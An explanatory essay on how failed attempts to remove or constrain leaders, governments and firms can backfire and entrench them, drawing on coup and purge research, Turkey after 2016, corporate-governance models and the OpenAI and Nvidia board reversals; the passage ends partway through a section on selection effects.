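# When attempts to constrain powerful leaders and firms leave them stronger

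## What it means for a constraint to backfire

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later the company announced that he would return, as DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported. Only one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him kept a seat on the new board.

Boards, legislatures, courts, army officers and foreign governments sometimes try to remove a powerful person or limit what a leader or organisation can do. Such an effort is a constraint attempt, and its target is the leader, government or firm it is aimed at. Many attempts succeed, but some of those that fail seem to leave the target more powerful than before. Scholars have looked for this pattern in coups, sanctions, prosecutions and regulation. It also matters for the companies that build the most capable AI systems,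 because their boards and regulators may one day need to overrule the people in charge.

### Four outcomes

An attempt to constrain a leader or firm works when it achieves its goal, as when a board dismisses the chief executive and the dismissal holds, or a regulator bans a practice and the firm stops. It partly works when the target concedes something less, like a president who survives impeachment but has to surrender control of the courts. It fails and changes nothing when the target stays in place and carries on as before. It backfires when it leaves the target with more power than the target would have had without the attempt.

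To see whether an attempt worked, worked in part or failed, an observer can hold the result against the aim. Did the chief executive leave? Did the firm drop the practice? When the answer is no, plain failure is the default reading. Anyone who wants to call the failure a backfire has to show something further, because the definition includes a situation that never happened, the one in which nobody made the attempt. (Credit for a success raises a causal question too, since a dismissed executive might have been about to resign. But the executive is gone either way.)

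### Stronger afterwards, and stronger because of it

Suppose a company has twenty senior posts, and in January the chief executive's appointees hold eight of them. The board tries to dismiss her and fails, and by December her appointees hold fourteen. She is stronger than she was in January, but the effect of the attempt depends on how many posts her appointees would have held by December if the board had not tried to dismiss her.

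| Posts her appointees would hold in December without the attempt | Posts they do hold | Effect of the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | Backfire: she gains 4 posts |
| 14 | 14 | None: she was heading there anyway |
| 17 | 14 | Restraint: she loses 3 posts |

If she was replacing six managers a year as older ones retired, she would have reached fourteen even if the board had done nothing. If she was on course for seventeen, the board slowed her down, but the December staff list wouldn't show it.

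Real targets are often on a rising path of this kind. In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, the political scientists Abel Escribà-Folch and Joan Timoneda use data on dictatorships from 1950 to 2010 to study personalisation, the shift of power from a ruling group or institution to one leader. They find that a ruler's personal power on average grows quickly in the first years of rule and levels off after about twenty. Part of this pattern may arise because only some rulers last long enough to appear in the later years. Still, a dictator who survives a coup attempt in year three and looks stronger in year five may only have gained the power that dictators usually gain in those years.

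Timing makes the problem worse, because members of a ruling group have most reason to stage a coup when they suspect that the ruler is gathering power at their expense. Attempts will therefore tend to come when the ruler is already gaining power. A simple before-and-after comparison then attributes to the attempt gains the ruler would have made anyway, and overstates backfire.

Commentary on current events usually just compares someone's power before and after an attempt to constrain them. On 20 November 2023, with Altman still out of OpenAI, Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* predicted that he would end up "more powerful than he was last week", whether or not he came back. That may well have been right. But the firing backfired only if it left Altman more powerful than he would have been had the board not acted, and his power the week before is only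 a rough guide to that.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the attempt to constrain the target, so researchers use a stand-in, such as similar targets that faced no attempt or the target's own earlier trend. Either can mislead. The choice of cases can also mislead, because spectacular comebacks are more likely to be recorded than quiet dismissals.

### Entrenchment

A backfire can be brief, as when a ruler's popularity jumps after a foreign threat and falls again within months. Entrenchment is a lasting increase in how hard it is to remove or overrule someone. It can happen without any attempt at constraint, as when legislators redraw electoral districts to protect their own seats. Some backfires are so damaging because they entrench their target, which makes the next attempt at constraint harder.

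Entrenchment also needs a baseline. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) defines it, in its most general sense, as making political change harder "than it otherwise would (or should) be". Long survival does not prove entrenchment. Laws against homicide have lasted because people want them. Social Security, the American public pension programme, may have lasted for the same reason. It is entrenched only if it has lasted because it created a group of beneficiaries strong enough to block a majority that would no longer vote for it.

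Levinson and Sachs explain that legal scholars use two baselines for judging entrenchment. One is how hard the change would be under a process that follows the wishes of the majority, and the other is how hard it was to set up the present arrangement. The second can give surprising answers. An unpopular incumbent whom nobody can dislodge, for example, does not count as entrenched if she had to beat a predecessor with the same advantages. For constraint attempts, the useful baseline is how hard removal would have been if nobody had tried to constrain the leader or firm, which is closer to the general definition. A founder who has held a majority of the votes since the company began is hard to remove, but a failed challenge has not entrenched that founder further if the founder's share of the votes is unchanged.

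Formal entrenchment works through the rules for making changes, such as by requiring a two-thirds vote. Levinson and Sachs focus more on functional entrenchment, which leaves those rules alone but changes who has the strength to use them. Their main example is Wisconsin in 2011, where a Republican legislature sharply curtailed the public-sector unions that tended to support Democrats but exempted all the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. A chief executive who survives a challenge might respond formally, by rewriting the bylaws, or functionally, by filling the board with friends. Outsiders will find the new board harder to object to than new bylaws because no rule has changed.

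Levinson and Sachs's account is too narrow for this subject in one respect. They take people's preferences as given, so they don't count a politician as entrenched if she becomes harder to beat because voters have come to like her. But an attack on a leader may make voters like the leader more. If that effect lasts, the leader is harder to remove, and it makes little difference to the next challenger whether the obstacle is a bylaw or popular support.

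### Four measures of power

The most obvious measure of whether a constraint has backfired is the leader's expected time in office, meaning how much longer the leader can expect to last at a given moment. Years already served are a poor substitute. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda criticise earlier studies for using length of tenure to measure personal power, because a long tenure is partly a result of having gained that power. Averages can also mislead. The dictators in their data stayed in office for almost nine years on average, but the median was five, so a minority of very long reigns pulls the average up.

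Control over appointments shows more of what a leader can do while in office. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda track personalisation with eight indicators, several of which concern appointments. Four cover the ruling party and civilian government: whether access to office depends on personal loyalty, whether the ruler has created a new party, whether the ruler controls appointments to the party's executive committee, and whether that committee is absent or only approves the ruler's decisions. The other four cover the armed forces: whether the ruler personally controls the security services, promotes loyal officers or forces others to retire, creates new armed units loyal to the ruler, and jails or kills officers without a fair trial. The equivalent questions for a company are milder, such as who chooses the directors and who chooses the senior managers.

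Control over money and other resources is the measure with the clearest mathematics. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) models a leader who has resources R, spends M on keeping supporters content, and can use the remainder, R − M, at will. A leader can therefore gain power without new income. If a failed challenge leaves supporters with fewer alternatives, the leader can spend less to keep them, so M falls and R − M grows.

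The last measure is the number of veto players, which Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines as individual or collective actors whose agreement is required for a change of the status quo. The count should include only those that can refuse in practice, which rules out a committee that approves whatever the leader sends it. What they can block also matters, because a body that can block the leader's removal protects the leader, even if it also limits the leader by blocking decisions.

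A leader's power can grow by one of these measures and shrink by another. A ruler may survive a coup attempt, purge the army and then lose half the treasury to sanctions. Anyone who claims that a constraint backfired should therefore specify which kind of power grew and over what period.

### Key supporters

Every leader needs the cooperation of certain people to stay in power. These key supporters are officers for a military ruler, voters for a president, and employees and investors for a chief executive. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues distinguish the selectorate, which is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, which is the smallest part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. A challenger has to draw enough people away from the leader's coalition to break it and also assemble a winning coalition of his own, so the leader can survive by preventing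 either step.

How leaders keep their supporters depends on how many they need. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of a leader with $1,000, who could spend it all on a public good, such as security or the rule of law, worth $20 to each person. If she needs ten supporters, she can instead give them $100 each, which they will prefer. If she needs a hundred, she can give them only $10 each, and they would rather have the public good.

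Supporters may also stay loyal without liking the leader, because a supporter who defects to a challenger cannot be sure of a place in the next coalition. In the model, the chance of getting one is W/S, the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If a coalition of ten is drawn from a pool of twenty, each person has an even chance. If the pool is a thousand, the chance is one in a hundred, and a challenger would have to offer a great deal to make up for it.

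In a talk at Harvard, published as Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita said that the theory covers corporations as well as governments. It fits corporations less well because skilled employees can often find work elsewhere, so they fear exclusion less than a courtier would and their threats to leave carry more weight. Clarke and Stone (2008) argue in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that the theory's statistics omit important variables, which biases the results. Their objection applies to the claim that coalition size accounts for most of the effects of democracy, but the more modest idea that leaders fall when the people they rely on desert them does not depend on those statistics.

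### When the right to dismiss is worthless

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders have limited control over the board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. They attribute the gap between formal and real authority to differences in information. A superior without time to study the options does best to accept the proposal of a better-informed subordinate with broadly similar aims, because an uninformed choice could turn out worse.

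That helps to explain why a board might leave a chief executive alone for years, but not how a board that has made up its mind can fail to get its way. Aghion and Tirole quote an older idea that fits that case better, the economist Herbert Simon's view that a boss has authority over a worker only because the worker permits it, and only within a certain range of instructions.

Dismissing a leader takes the cooperation of many people. Staff have to take orders from the successor, banks have to honour the successor's signature, and investors have to keep supplying money. A court may confirm that the board had the right to dismiss the leader, but if the engineers walk out, the board must choose between losing them and bringing the leader back. Much depends on whether the threat to leave is credible. Employees who have nowhere else to go may be bluffing, and a board that can wait a month may find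 that its formal authority was enough.

Of the three kinds of support that recur in these cases, staff loyalty has the most immediate effect, because employees can stop work at once. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to do this when they said they would follow Altman to Microsoft.

Investor dependence arises when an organisation needs money from people who want the leader to stay. Understanding AI noted that Microsoft's investment gave it no formal control over OpenAI, but that OpenAI's need for more funding gave Microsoft leverage. Investors in listed companies show their preferences through the share price. The chipmaker Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026, days after its chair had said that the board "does not intend" to (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Its shares surged after the reinstatement (Scripps News,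 2026, *Nvidia stock surges after Jensen Huang reinstated as CEO*).

Public sympathy is slower and more diffuse. It reaches a leader through voters, customers, and officials who answer to voters. One form is the rally effect, in which support for a leader rises because outsiders have attacked or pressured the leader or the country.

### Three views of why it happens

On one view, a failed attempt to constrain a leader or firm itself makes the target stronger, for instance by exposing opponents, whom the target can then remove, and by discouraging anyone else from trying. On another, the failure only reveals power the target already had, and the target gains little or nothing. On a third, constraint usually works when carried out well, and the famous backfires are mostly botched attempts that drew more attention than the successes.

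## The view that a failed attempt makes its target stronger

Opponents of a powerful leader usually hide because open opposition is dangerous. The leader doesn't know exactly who they are, and they don't know how many others would join them. On this view, a failed attempt to remove the leader exposes the opponents and shows them that too few others will join. It also gives the leader grounds for a purge and a chance to rewrite the rules while resistance is weak.

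### From exposure to new rules

A failed attempt to remove a leader exposes the leader's opponents. An officer who sends tanks to the presidential palace can no longer deny his opposition, as he could when he only grumbled in private. A director's vote to dismiss the chief executive is recorded in the minutes. The attempt also shows who stayed loyal and who waited to see which side would win, so the leader learns whom to promote as well as whom to sack.

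Removing these opponents earlier would have been risky, since a general who expects to be dismissed may use his troops while he still has them. In Uganda in 1971, President Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, and Amin overthrew him. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and lost power to Musharraf's supporters within hours. After a failed coup, the rebel general is probably in prison. The public has also seen a crime that seems to call for punishment, so a purge that would have looked like a power grab a month earlier now looks like self-defence.

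The justification can also extend to people well beyond the plotters. Conspirators work in secret, so a leader can always claim that the plot was wider than it looked, and outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise.

By this point the leader has removed some opponents and frightened others, and can change the constitution or the bylaws with little resistance. Changing the rules entrenches a temporary advantage, because fear fades within a few years but the new rules stay in force until somebody is strong enough to change them back.

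### Why the remaining opponents stop coordinating

Suppose an officer gains 10 if he joins a coup that succeeds, loses 20 if he joins one that fails, and gets nothing if he stays out. If he puts the chance of success at p, joining is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 2/3. At p = 0.7, joining is worth 7 − 6 = 1, so he joins. Then a coup fails, the leader purges the army, and the officer's estimate drops to 0.4. Joining is now worth 4 − 12 = −8. If the other officers face the same stakes and make the same estimate, nobody joins, even though their opinions of the leader haven't changed.

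The officers in this example were barely willing to act, and a fall in their estimated chance of success from 0.7 to 0.65 would have stopped them. A coup needs many participants, so each officer who drops out lowers the chance of success for the others, and a little bad news can break up a large conspiracy. Harsher punishment also deters officers. If the leader raises the loss for failure from 20 to 40, an officer needs a chance of success above 0.8.

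Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that purges of high-ranking officers could also discourage unrest in the wider population, because they show that the regime can identify and remove even powerful opponents.

But if opponents have only changed their expectations, they can change them back. A failed coup shows who was loyal on one day, and after a few years it is a poor guide to who is loyal now. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda accordingly say that the threat from a ruler's inner circle weakens only temporarily. The failed coup reveals a threat from inside the regime, which gives the ruler a motive to act, but the ruler has a limited time to do so.

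### Purges under 438 dictators

Koga's doctoral dissertation at Emory University, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (2013), turns this reasoning into a model and tests it on military purges. Koga argues that rulers purge their armies when a coup is temporarily unlikely to succeed, not when they most fear one, as many scholars had assumed, because a strong army would answer a purge with a coup. A failed coup creates such an opportunity, and so does a successful one, since it shows that enough armed men support the new ruler.

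The model has two periods. A coup launched now would succeed with probability p, and one launched later would succeed with probability q on average. The ruler first chooses how hard to purge, c, which cuts the later probability to q/(1 + c). The officers then either launch a coup at once or wait. They wait as long as their later chance of success, q/(1 + c), is at least p. The ruler therefore purges up to that limit, c = q/p − 1.

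Suppose a coup would normally succeed four times in ten, but only two times in ten just after a failed attempt. Then c = 1, and the purge cuts the officers' later chances from 0.4 to 0.2. The ruler has made their temporary weakness last into the second period, and the officers accept the purge because fighting now would give them no better odds.

Koga tested the argument using news archives and country histories covering 438 dictators in 110 countries from 1969 to 2003. A year counted as a purge year if the ruler dismissed, demoted or replaced potential rivals among military officers or the ministers in charge of the security forces. Dismissals purely for incompetence or corruption did not count. The data covered about 3,200 years of rule, with purges in 320 of them. Koga then compared rulers who had foiled a coup with rulers who had never faced a failed coup, controlling for regime type,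 national income, involvement in war and other factors.

Just after a failed coup, the yearly probability of a purge was about seven percentage points higher. This is a large increase, since purges occur in only one year in ten. Six years later the gap was still about five points, and after eight years it was no longer statistically significant. Rulers who had taken power in a coup also purged more than other rulers, but only in about their first five years.

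Punishment of the plotters explains only part of the purging that follows a failed coup. About 80 per cent of purges in the first year punished plotters, but the share fell to 36 per cent in the second year and to zero after that, while the rate of purging stayed higher for years. The purges also fell on the officers best placed to organise a coup. A failed coup raised the probability of a purge that reached the highest ranks by 4.5 percentage points and of one that stopped at the middle ranks by 2 points, but made no real difference to purges confined to ordinary soldiers.

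The evidence for deterrence is much weaker. If a failed coup discouraged the remaining opponents, successful coups should have become rarer afterwards, but Koga found no statistically significant fall. Another failed coup became more likely, with a probability of about 5 per cent in the following year, compared with 2 per cent for a ruler who had never faced one. Koga attributes this to a few extremists who keep trying without enough support. In Ghana, for example, Jerry Rawlings foiled a coup in 1982 and two more in the next two years. But the same figures could also come from countries with deeply divided armies, where both failed coups and purges would be common even if neither caused the other.

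A purge also does not by itself show that a ruler has gained power. Koga checked the rulers who purged most often against another dataset and found that about 71 per cent of them ran regimes classed as wholly or partly personalist, meaning that power had shifted to the ruler. The dissertation leaves open whether the purges caused this shift. Later statistical tests on coups address that question more directly. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016), a journal article by the same author, builds its main case on successful coups and moves failed ones to an appendix. The research therefore gives stronger support to the claim that rulers purge after surviving a coup than to the claim that their opponents then give up.

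### Turkey after July 2016

Turkey fits the whole sequence best. On 15 July 2016, a faction of the armed forces used tanks and fighter jets in Ankara and Istanbul as it tried to overthrow the government of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Civilians took to the streets alongside the security forces, and the attempt collapsed within hours. It left 253 people dead and more than 2,700 injured, according to the official figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye marks 10th anniversary of 2016 coup attempt* (2026). Erdoğan blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric living in the United States, whose movement denies any involvement.

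On 21 July parliament approved a three-month state of emergency. It then extended it seven times, and for two years Erdoğan governed largely by decree. By 30 October 2016 the authorities had sacked or suspended more than 100,000 people and arrested 37,000, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2016). SWP, a German research institute, puts the eventual number of dismissals from public jobs at around 130,000, and DW puts it at more than 125,000. DW also gives an official figure of roughly 390,000 people detained or arrested between 2016 and 2025 on suspicion of ties to the Gülen movement, about 113,000 of whom were placed in pretrial detention. The government also shut 131 media companies, including 45 newspapers, according to SWP.

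Very few of these people can have taken part in the coup. In 2026 the justice minister said that courts had convicted 127,102 people over alleged links to the movement. The Stockholm Center for Freedom, which is critical of the government, reported in *More than 5000 accused of Gülen links caught trying to cross* that official figures show 4,891 convictions for direct participation in the coup attempt. That is about 26 convictions for alleged links for each conviction for taking part. The government answers that the whole movement is a terrorist organisation and was behind the coup, which is the sort of claim that lets a justification for punishing the plotters extend to people who took no part.

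The purge also removed people who might have reviewed it. SWP counts 4,000 judges and prosecutors who lost their posts. Rechters voor Rechters' *Joint Statement on 10 years of Destruction of Judicial Independence* (2026) puts the figure at more than 4,500 and objects that the dismissals were collective and lacked evidence against individuals.

In April 2017, while the emergency was still in force, Erdoğan put constitutional amendments to a referendum, and about 51 per cent of voters approved them. Demokraatti's *Turkin oppositio on yhä ahtaammalla* (2026) recounts that they replaced Turkey's parliamentary system with a strongly presidential one. Kurier's *Zehn Jahre nach dem Putsch in der Türkei* (2026) argues that the state of emergency paved the way for this change. In July 2018, the month Erdoğan took office with the new powers, another decree dismissed close to 20,000 state employees,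 according to Proto Thema's *Turkish failed coup* (2018). The emergency ended later that month, but parliament had already begun to write its measures into ordinary law. Arrested Lawyers Initiative's *Turkey's post-coup crackdown nine years on* (2025) argues that emergency rule has become the norm.

### How much of the agenda came before the coup attempt

Erdoğan controlled more appointments in 2018 than he had in June 2016, and fewer people could block his decisions. But he had wanted much of this power for years.

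Erdoğan's conflict with the Gülen movement dates from December 2013, when corruption investigations implicated him, his relatives and his inner circle. According to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's post-coup crackdown, 10 years on*, he called the investigations a Gülenist conspiracy, began to act against the movement, and designated it a terrorist organisation in May 2016, two months before the coup attempt. The first decree listing people to dismiss came out six days after the state of emergency began. Police arrested many judges even sooner, while tanks were still on the streets and, as Arrested Lawyers Initiative points out, nobody could yet know who was behind the coup.

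Officials probably already had the names of the judges they wanted to remove, since they could hardly have picked them out from several thousand based on the events of one night. If so, exposure mattered less in Turkey than the theory implies, at least outside the army, and justification mattered more. The coup attempt gave the government a justification for acting against people it already distrusted. Erdoğan still uses it. In July 2026 he called the night "a great victory of democracy", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Erdoğan says Türkiye 'stronger' 10 years after failed coup*.

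Erdoğan's party had also wanted a presidential system before the coup attempt. It campaigned for one in 2015, and that November won 317 of the 550 seats in parliament, 13 short of the 330 votes needed to call a referendum on the constitution. After the attempt, a nationalist opposition party that had been against the change supported it, and the amendments passed in January 2017 with 339 votes. Those extra votes are the best evidence that the attempt affected the rules. But a party that close to its goal might have found 13 votes without the coup attempt, through a bargain or another election.

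Analysts quoted in the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Failed 2016 coup accelerated Turkey's slide into autocracy, analysts say* describe the coup attempt as speeding up an existing trend, which fits this record. If the attempt only brought forward changes that Erdoğan would have made by 2020 anyway, it left him much stronger than he would otherwise have been for three years, but hardly any stronger after that. The presidential system might be one of those changes. The dismissal of more than 125,000 people is harder to explain as one, because the government had done nothing on that scale during two and a half years of open conflict with the movement before July 2016.

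## The view that the failure only reveals power already held

Most of the soldiers and civilians who defeated Turkey's coup attempt in July 2016 would presumably have resisted one in June as well, and Erdoğan's party already held most of the seats in parliament. Anyone who had known in June how people would react to a coup would have judged Erdoğan very hard to overthrow, and would have learned little from the coup's failure.

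The best argument for this view is that challengers who can see they would lose mostly don't try, so those who try and lose have usually underestimated their target. Observers of failed attempts would therefore keep finding targets that were stronger than people had thought, even if no attempt had ever added to a target's power.

Economists have developed this idea furthest for companies, where they can express a leader's hold over the organisation in money.

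### A firm worth 100 with its leader and 70 without

Suppose a firm is worth 100 with its leader and 70 with the best available successor, before it pays either of them. The gap of 30 is the leader's indispensability. She can demand up to that much in salary, perks or freedom to pursue pet projects. If she demanded 31, the shareholders would keep 69 and would do better to dismiss her. How much she gets depends on how well each side bargains. An even split would give her 15 and leave the shareholders 85.

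Chief executives may get more than half of the surplus they bargain over with boards. Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value*, estimated a model in which boards learn about a chief executive's ability and bargain over pay, and found that most of the surplus goes to the chief executive as pay.

The gap depends on the successor as much as on the leader. It is close to zero for a brilliant executive with an equally brilliant deputy, but may be large for a mediocre executive if nobody else understands the business.

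### How managers make themselves costly to replace

The economists Shleifer and Vishny (1989) argue in *Management Entrenchment* that managers have reason to widen the gap on purpose, with shareholders' money. A secretary can do it on a small scale by designing a filing system that nobody else can follow. A chief executive who knows railways can do it by upgrading the firm's railway when shareholders would be better off with a dividend. The more the firm invests in its railway, the more it needs someone who is good at running one.

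In their model, the leader runs one line of business better than any successor would, and the firm cannot get its money back by selling that business. The board lets the investment through because it cannot judge it well, and negotiates the leader's pay only afterwards. The leader owns a small share of the firm. Once the firm has spent the money, the gap is

gap = (a_L − a_S) × B(I)

where a_L and a_S are the abilities of the leader and the successor, I is the amount invested, and B(I) is the profit from that investment per unit of ability, before subtracting its cost. The leader's pay rises with the gap, but by less than the gap does.

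In the example, the leader has an ability of 10, her successor has an ability of 7, and B is 10, so the firm earns 100 under her and 70 under the successor. Suppose she proposes a project that costs 25 and raises B to 12. The firm would then earn 120 under her and 84 under a successor. The project loses 5, because it adds only 20 to earnings under her, but it widens the gap between her and a successor from 30 to 36. If she receives half the gap, her pay rises from 15 to 18. If she also owns 1 per cent of the shares, her stake loses only 0.08 in value, far less than the 3 she gains in pay.

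Leaders in the model always invest more than is best for the firm. At the level that is best for the firm, a little more investment just pays for itself, so it costs the leader almost nothing as a shareholder but still widens the gap.

A leader gains more in this respect by winning the loyalty of the best staff than by hiring more staff, whom a successor can dismiss. If the best staff have only her word that they will be promoted and paid well, they may expect less from a successor and leave when she does. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that such a leader will make sure her departure is disruptive. In their example, the film-maker Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive, his friend Steve Ross, left.

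A large gap therefore doesn't prove merit. If the leader in the example had built the firm differently, it might have been worth 105 with her and 100 with a successor. A long, quiet tenure doesn't prove that there is a gap, either. Shleifer and Vishny allow for lenient boards, which act only when a successor would do better by more than some margin. If that margin is 10 and the firm is worth 65 under its leader, she keeps her job even though a successor would make it worth 70. A failed dismissal is better evidence of a gap because it shows that the board was willing to act.

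### Why success weakens the board

A leader can also gain power by doing well. Hermalin and Weisbach's *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998) presents a model in which the existing directors and the chief executive negotiate, openly or tacitly, over who will fill vacancies on the board. The chief executive prefers directors who are less independent because they monitor her less. Her bargaining power comes from her perceived ability relative to possible successors.

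A simplified example shows why a board would agree to be weakened. Suppose a firm is equally likely to be worth 60 or 100 under its new chief executive, and would be worth 70 under a successor. Without monitoring, the board keeps her and expects 80. With monitoring, it discovers the bad case and replaces her, so it expects 85, which makes monitoring worth 5. After some good years, the board puts the chance of the bad case at only one in ten. It now expects 96 without monitoring and 97 with it, so monitoring is worth only 1. The expected gap between her and a successor, without monitoring, has grown from 10 to 26. If she asks for friendlier directors, the firm loses at most 1 if the board agrees, but could lose about 26 if the board refuses and she leaves.

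On this view, a leader may have a friendly board because of good performance years earlier. If an attempt to dismiss the leader fails, outsiders notice the friendly board for the first time and may think the failure produced it.

In *CEO-Board Dynamics* (2019), Graham, Kim and Leary tested such predictions with data on more than 16,000 chief executives of American listed companies from 1918 to 2011. The direction of the results fits the theory. Boards become less independent the longer a chief executive serves, and the decline is steeper after strong performance. Powerful chief executives are also less likely to lose their jobs when the company does badly. But the effect on boards is tiny. The independent share of the board falls by an average of 0.14 percentage points per year of tenure, so a typical board of ten would take about 70 years to lose one independent director.

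The decline disappeared after 2002, when new stock exchange rules required most directors to be independent. Long-serving chief executives then became more likely to also be made chair of the board. This would be expected if their power came from their bargaining position, since they could still use it to gain things the rule didn't restrict.

Evidence from chief executives' deaths is harder to reconcile with the theory. In an earlier version of the paper, *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (2017), the economists reasoned that share prices should fall when powerful chief executives die if their power comes from superior ability, and rise if they are merely entrenched. Returns were about 3 per cent higher around the deaths of founders, long-serving chief executives and those who also chaired the board than around other chief executives' deaths, which Graham and colleagues read as a sign of entrenchment.

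But a dismissed leader, unlike one who dies, can take staff and customers with her. Shleifer and Vishny use this difference to explain how a share price can rise on an executive's death even though dismissing her would have hurt the firm. In the example, the shareholders have 85 after paying the leader 15. If she dies and the staff stay, the firm might be worth 88 under a successor, a gain of 3. If the board dismisses her and the staff follow her, it is worth 70, a loss of 15. The evidence from deaths therefore counts against the idea that powerful leaders are unusually able, but it does not show that a board could safely dismiss them.

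### What a board learns by trying

If everyone knew that the gap was 30, the leader would never demand more than 30 and the board would never dismiss her for demanding less. But boards don't know the gap. Directors learn from each year's results what the firm is worth with its leader, but they can't learn what it would be worth without her until she leaves.

Suppose the leader demands 20, which would leave the shareholders 80. The board thinks the firm would be worth either 70 or 95 under a successor, and considers the two equally likely. The average is 82.5, so the board dismisses her. If the figure turns out to be 95, she stays out and the shareholders are 15 better off than if they had met her demand. If it is 70, key staff resign, customers waver, and the board soon sees that it would be better off taking her back on her terms.

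The dismissal was reasonable given what the directors knew. Its failure has changed only the estimates of what the firm is worth with and without its leader, not the actual values. The directors thought on average that the gap between those values was 17.5, and now they know it is 30. Employees, lenders and the leader herself may revise their estimates too.

### When people act on what they have learned

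A problem for the pure form of this view is that a leader's power depends partly on what others believe about it. Under an even split, a board that thinks the gap is 17.5 would give its leader 8.75, but it would give her 15 if it knew the gap was 30. She could have threatened to resign before, but the directors might have thought she was bluffing. After the failed dismissal, they know how much they would lose if she left. If nothing else would have persuaded them, the attempt has backfired, even though the gap was already 30.

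The same thing can happen to governments. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models a regime that falls if the share of people who attack it reaches a threshold θ, which measures the regime's strength. Nobody knows θ exactly, but each person has a private estimate. Like the officers deciding whether to join a coup, people attack only if they think the chance of success is high enough.

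Suppose the regime's strength, θ, is 0.4 and 30 per cent of people attack. The regime survives, and anyone who knows the size of the attack can now rule out a θ of 0.3 or less. People who had hoped it was 0.2 become more cautious. In the model, if no new information arrives after the first attack, nobody attacks again, even though an attack by half the population would have succeeded. The regime's strength has been 0.4 throughout, so it is safer only because people now think it is stronger.

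In the model, as in Koga's account of coups, that safety may not last. Another attack becomes possible as people gather new information, so quiet periods can alternate with crises. When a more aggressive attack fails, people raise their estimates of the regime's strength by more, and they need more new information before they are willing to try again.

People who learn of the gap can also change it. Shleifer and Vishny mention loans that fall due if the management changes. A bank that has watched a dismissal nearly wreck a company has good reason to ask for such a term, and with that term in place, the firm might be worth only 60 without its leader. But the board can also respond, by grooming a deputy and offering key staff contracts that don't depend on the leader. If that raises the firm's value under a successor to 85, the gap falls to 15, and the failed attempt has left the leader weaker.

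### Telling revelation from causation

If a failed attempt only reveals power, the target's control afterwards should be no greater than its earlier position predicts. To check this, a researcher would need facts from before the attempt, such as whether the firm had a credible successor and how many key employees could easily leave, and would then compare the target with leaders in similar positions. In the example, better information alone would produce a rise from 8.75 to 15. A rise to 25 with the same gap would need another explanation, such as the departure of directors who used to refuse the leader's demands.

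A sudden change after a failed challenge does not show whether the failure gave the leader new power or revealed power the leader already had. Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman soon lost their seats on OpenAI's board, whereas ordinary bargaining, at the pace Graham and colleagues measured, takes centuries to replace three independent directors. But a board that suddenly learns it has underestimated its chief executive would also make large concessions at once.

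A better test would compare leaders who survive a dismissal with leaders whose value becomes clear in another way, such as when a rival firm offers them a job and their staff say they would follow. Both events reveal the leader's value, but only a dismissal creates a fight that exposes and removes opponents. If the two groups gain similar amounts of control, the gains probably come mostly from the information revealed. If those who survive a dismissal gain more, the fight itself has probably added to their power.

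A later fall in the gap would also help separate the two explanations. Suppose a strong deputy emerges and the firm would now be worth 95 without its leader. A leader whose power rested on the gap should then have to make concessions, while one who used the failed attempt to rewrite the bylaws or fill the board with friends could carry on as before.

These tests assume that researchers know what kind of power an attempt has revealed, which is disputed in Nvidia's case. When the board reinstated Jensen Huang, its chair said this was in the best interests of stockholders, employees, partners and customers, and the rise in the share price suggests that investors agreed. But *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that President Trump, who has a close personal relationship with Huang, had publicly called for the reinstatement and took credit for it, saying,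 "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

If Trump's account is right, the reversal revealed a powerful ally as well as, or instead of, a gap in ability. Huang already had that friendship, but the directors may have learned only then that the president would use it on his behalf. They would have to take that into account before trying to remove him again.

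## The view that constraint usually works when well carried out

The attempts to remove Erdoğan, Altman and Huang all failed and made headlines around the world. Most dismissals attract far less attention. A board asks a chief executive to resign, the chief executive goes, and a year later few people outside the industry remember it. On this view, backfires are a small share of constraint attempts and seem common only because people remember them. The view also holds that most backfires happen because the people who tried to remove the leader did it badly. The claim about memory could be right even if the claim about bad execution is wrong.

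### Nine of the twenty cases people remember

Suppose boards make 100 attempts to dismiss their chief executives, and 70 succeed, 20 fail harmlessly and 10 backfire. Years later, people remember some of these outcomes much better than others.

| Outcome | Attempts | Share people remember | Cases people remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 70 | 10% | 7 |
| Harmless failure | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Backfire | 10 | 90% | 9 |
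| Total | 100 | | 20 |

In this example, backfires are 10 per cent of the attempts but 45 per cent of the cases people remember. This is a selection effect, an error that arises because some kinds of cases are more likely than others to attract notice. It also makes failed attempts seem more likely to backfire than they are. One in three failed attempts backfires, but among the failures people remember, nine in thirteen did.

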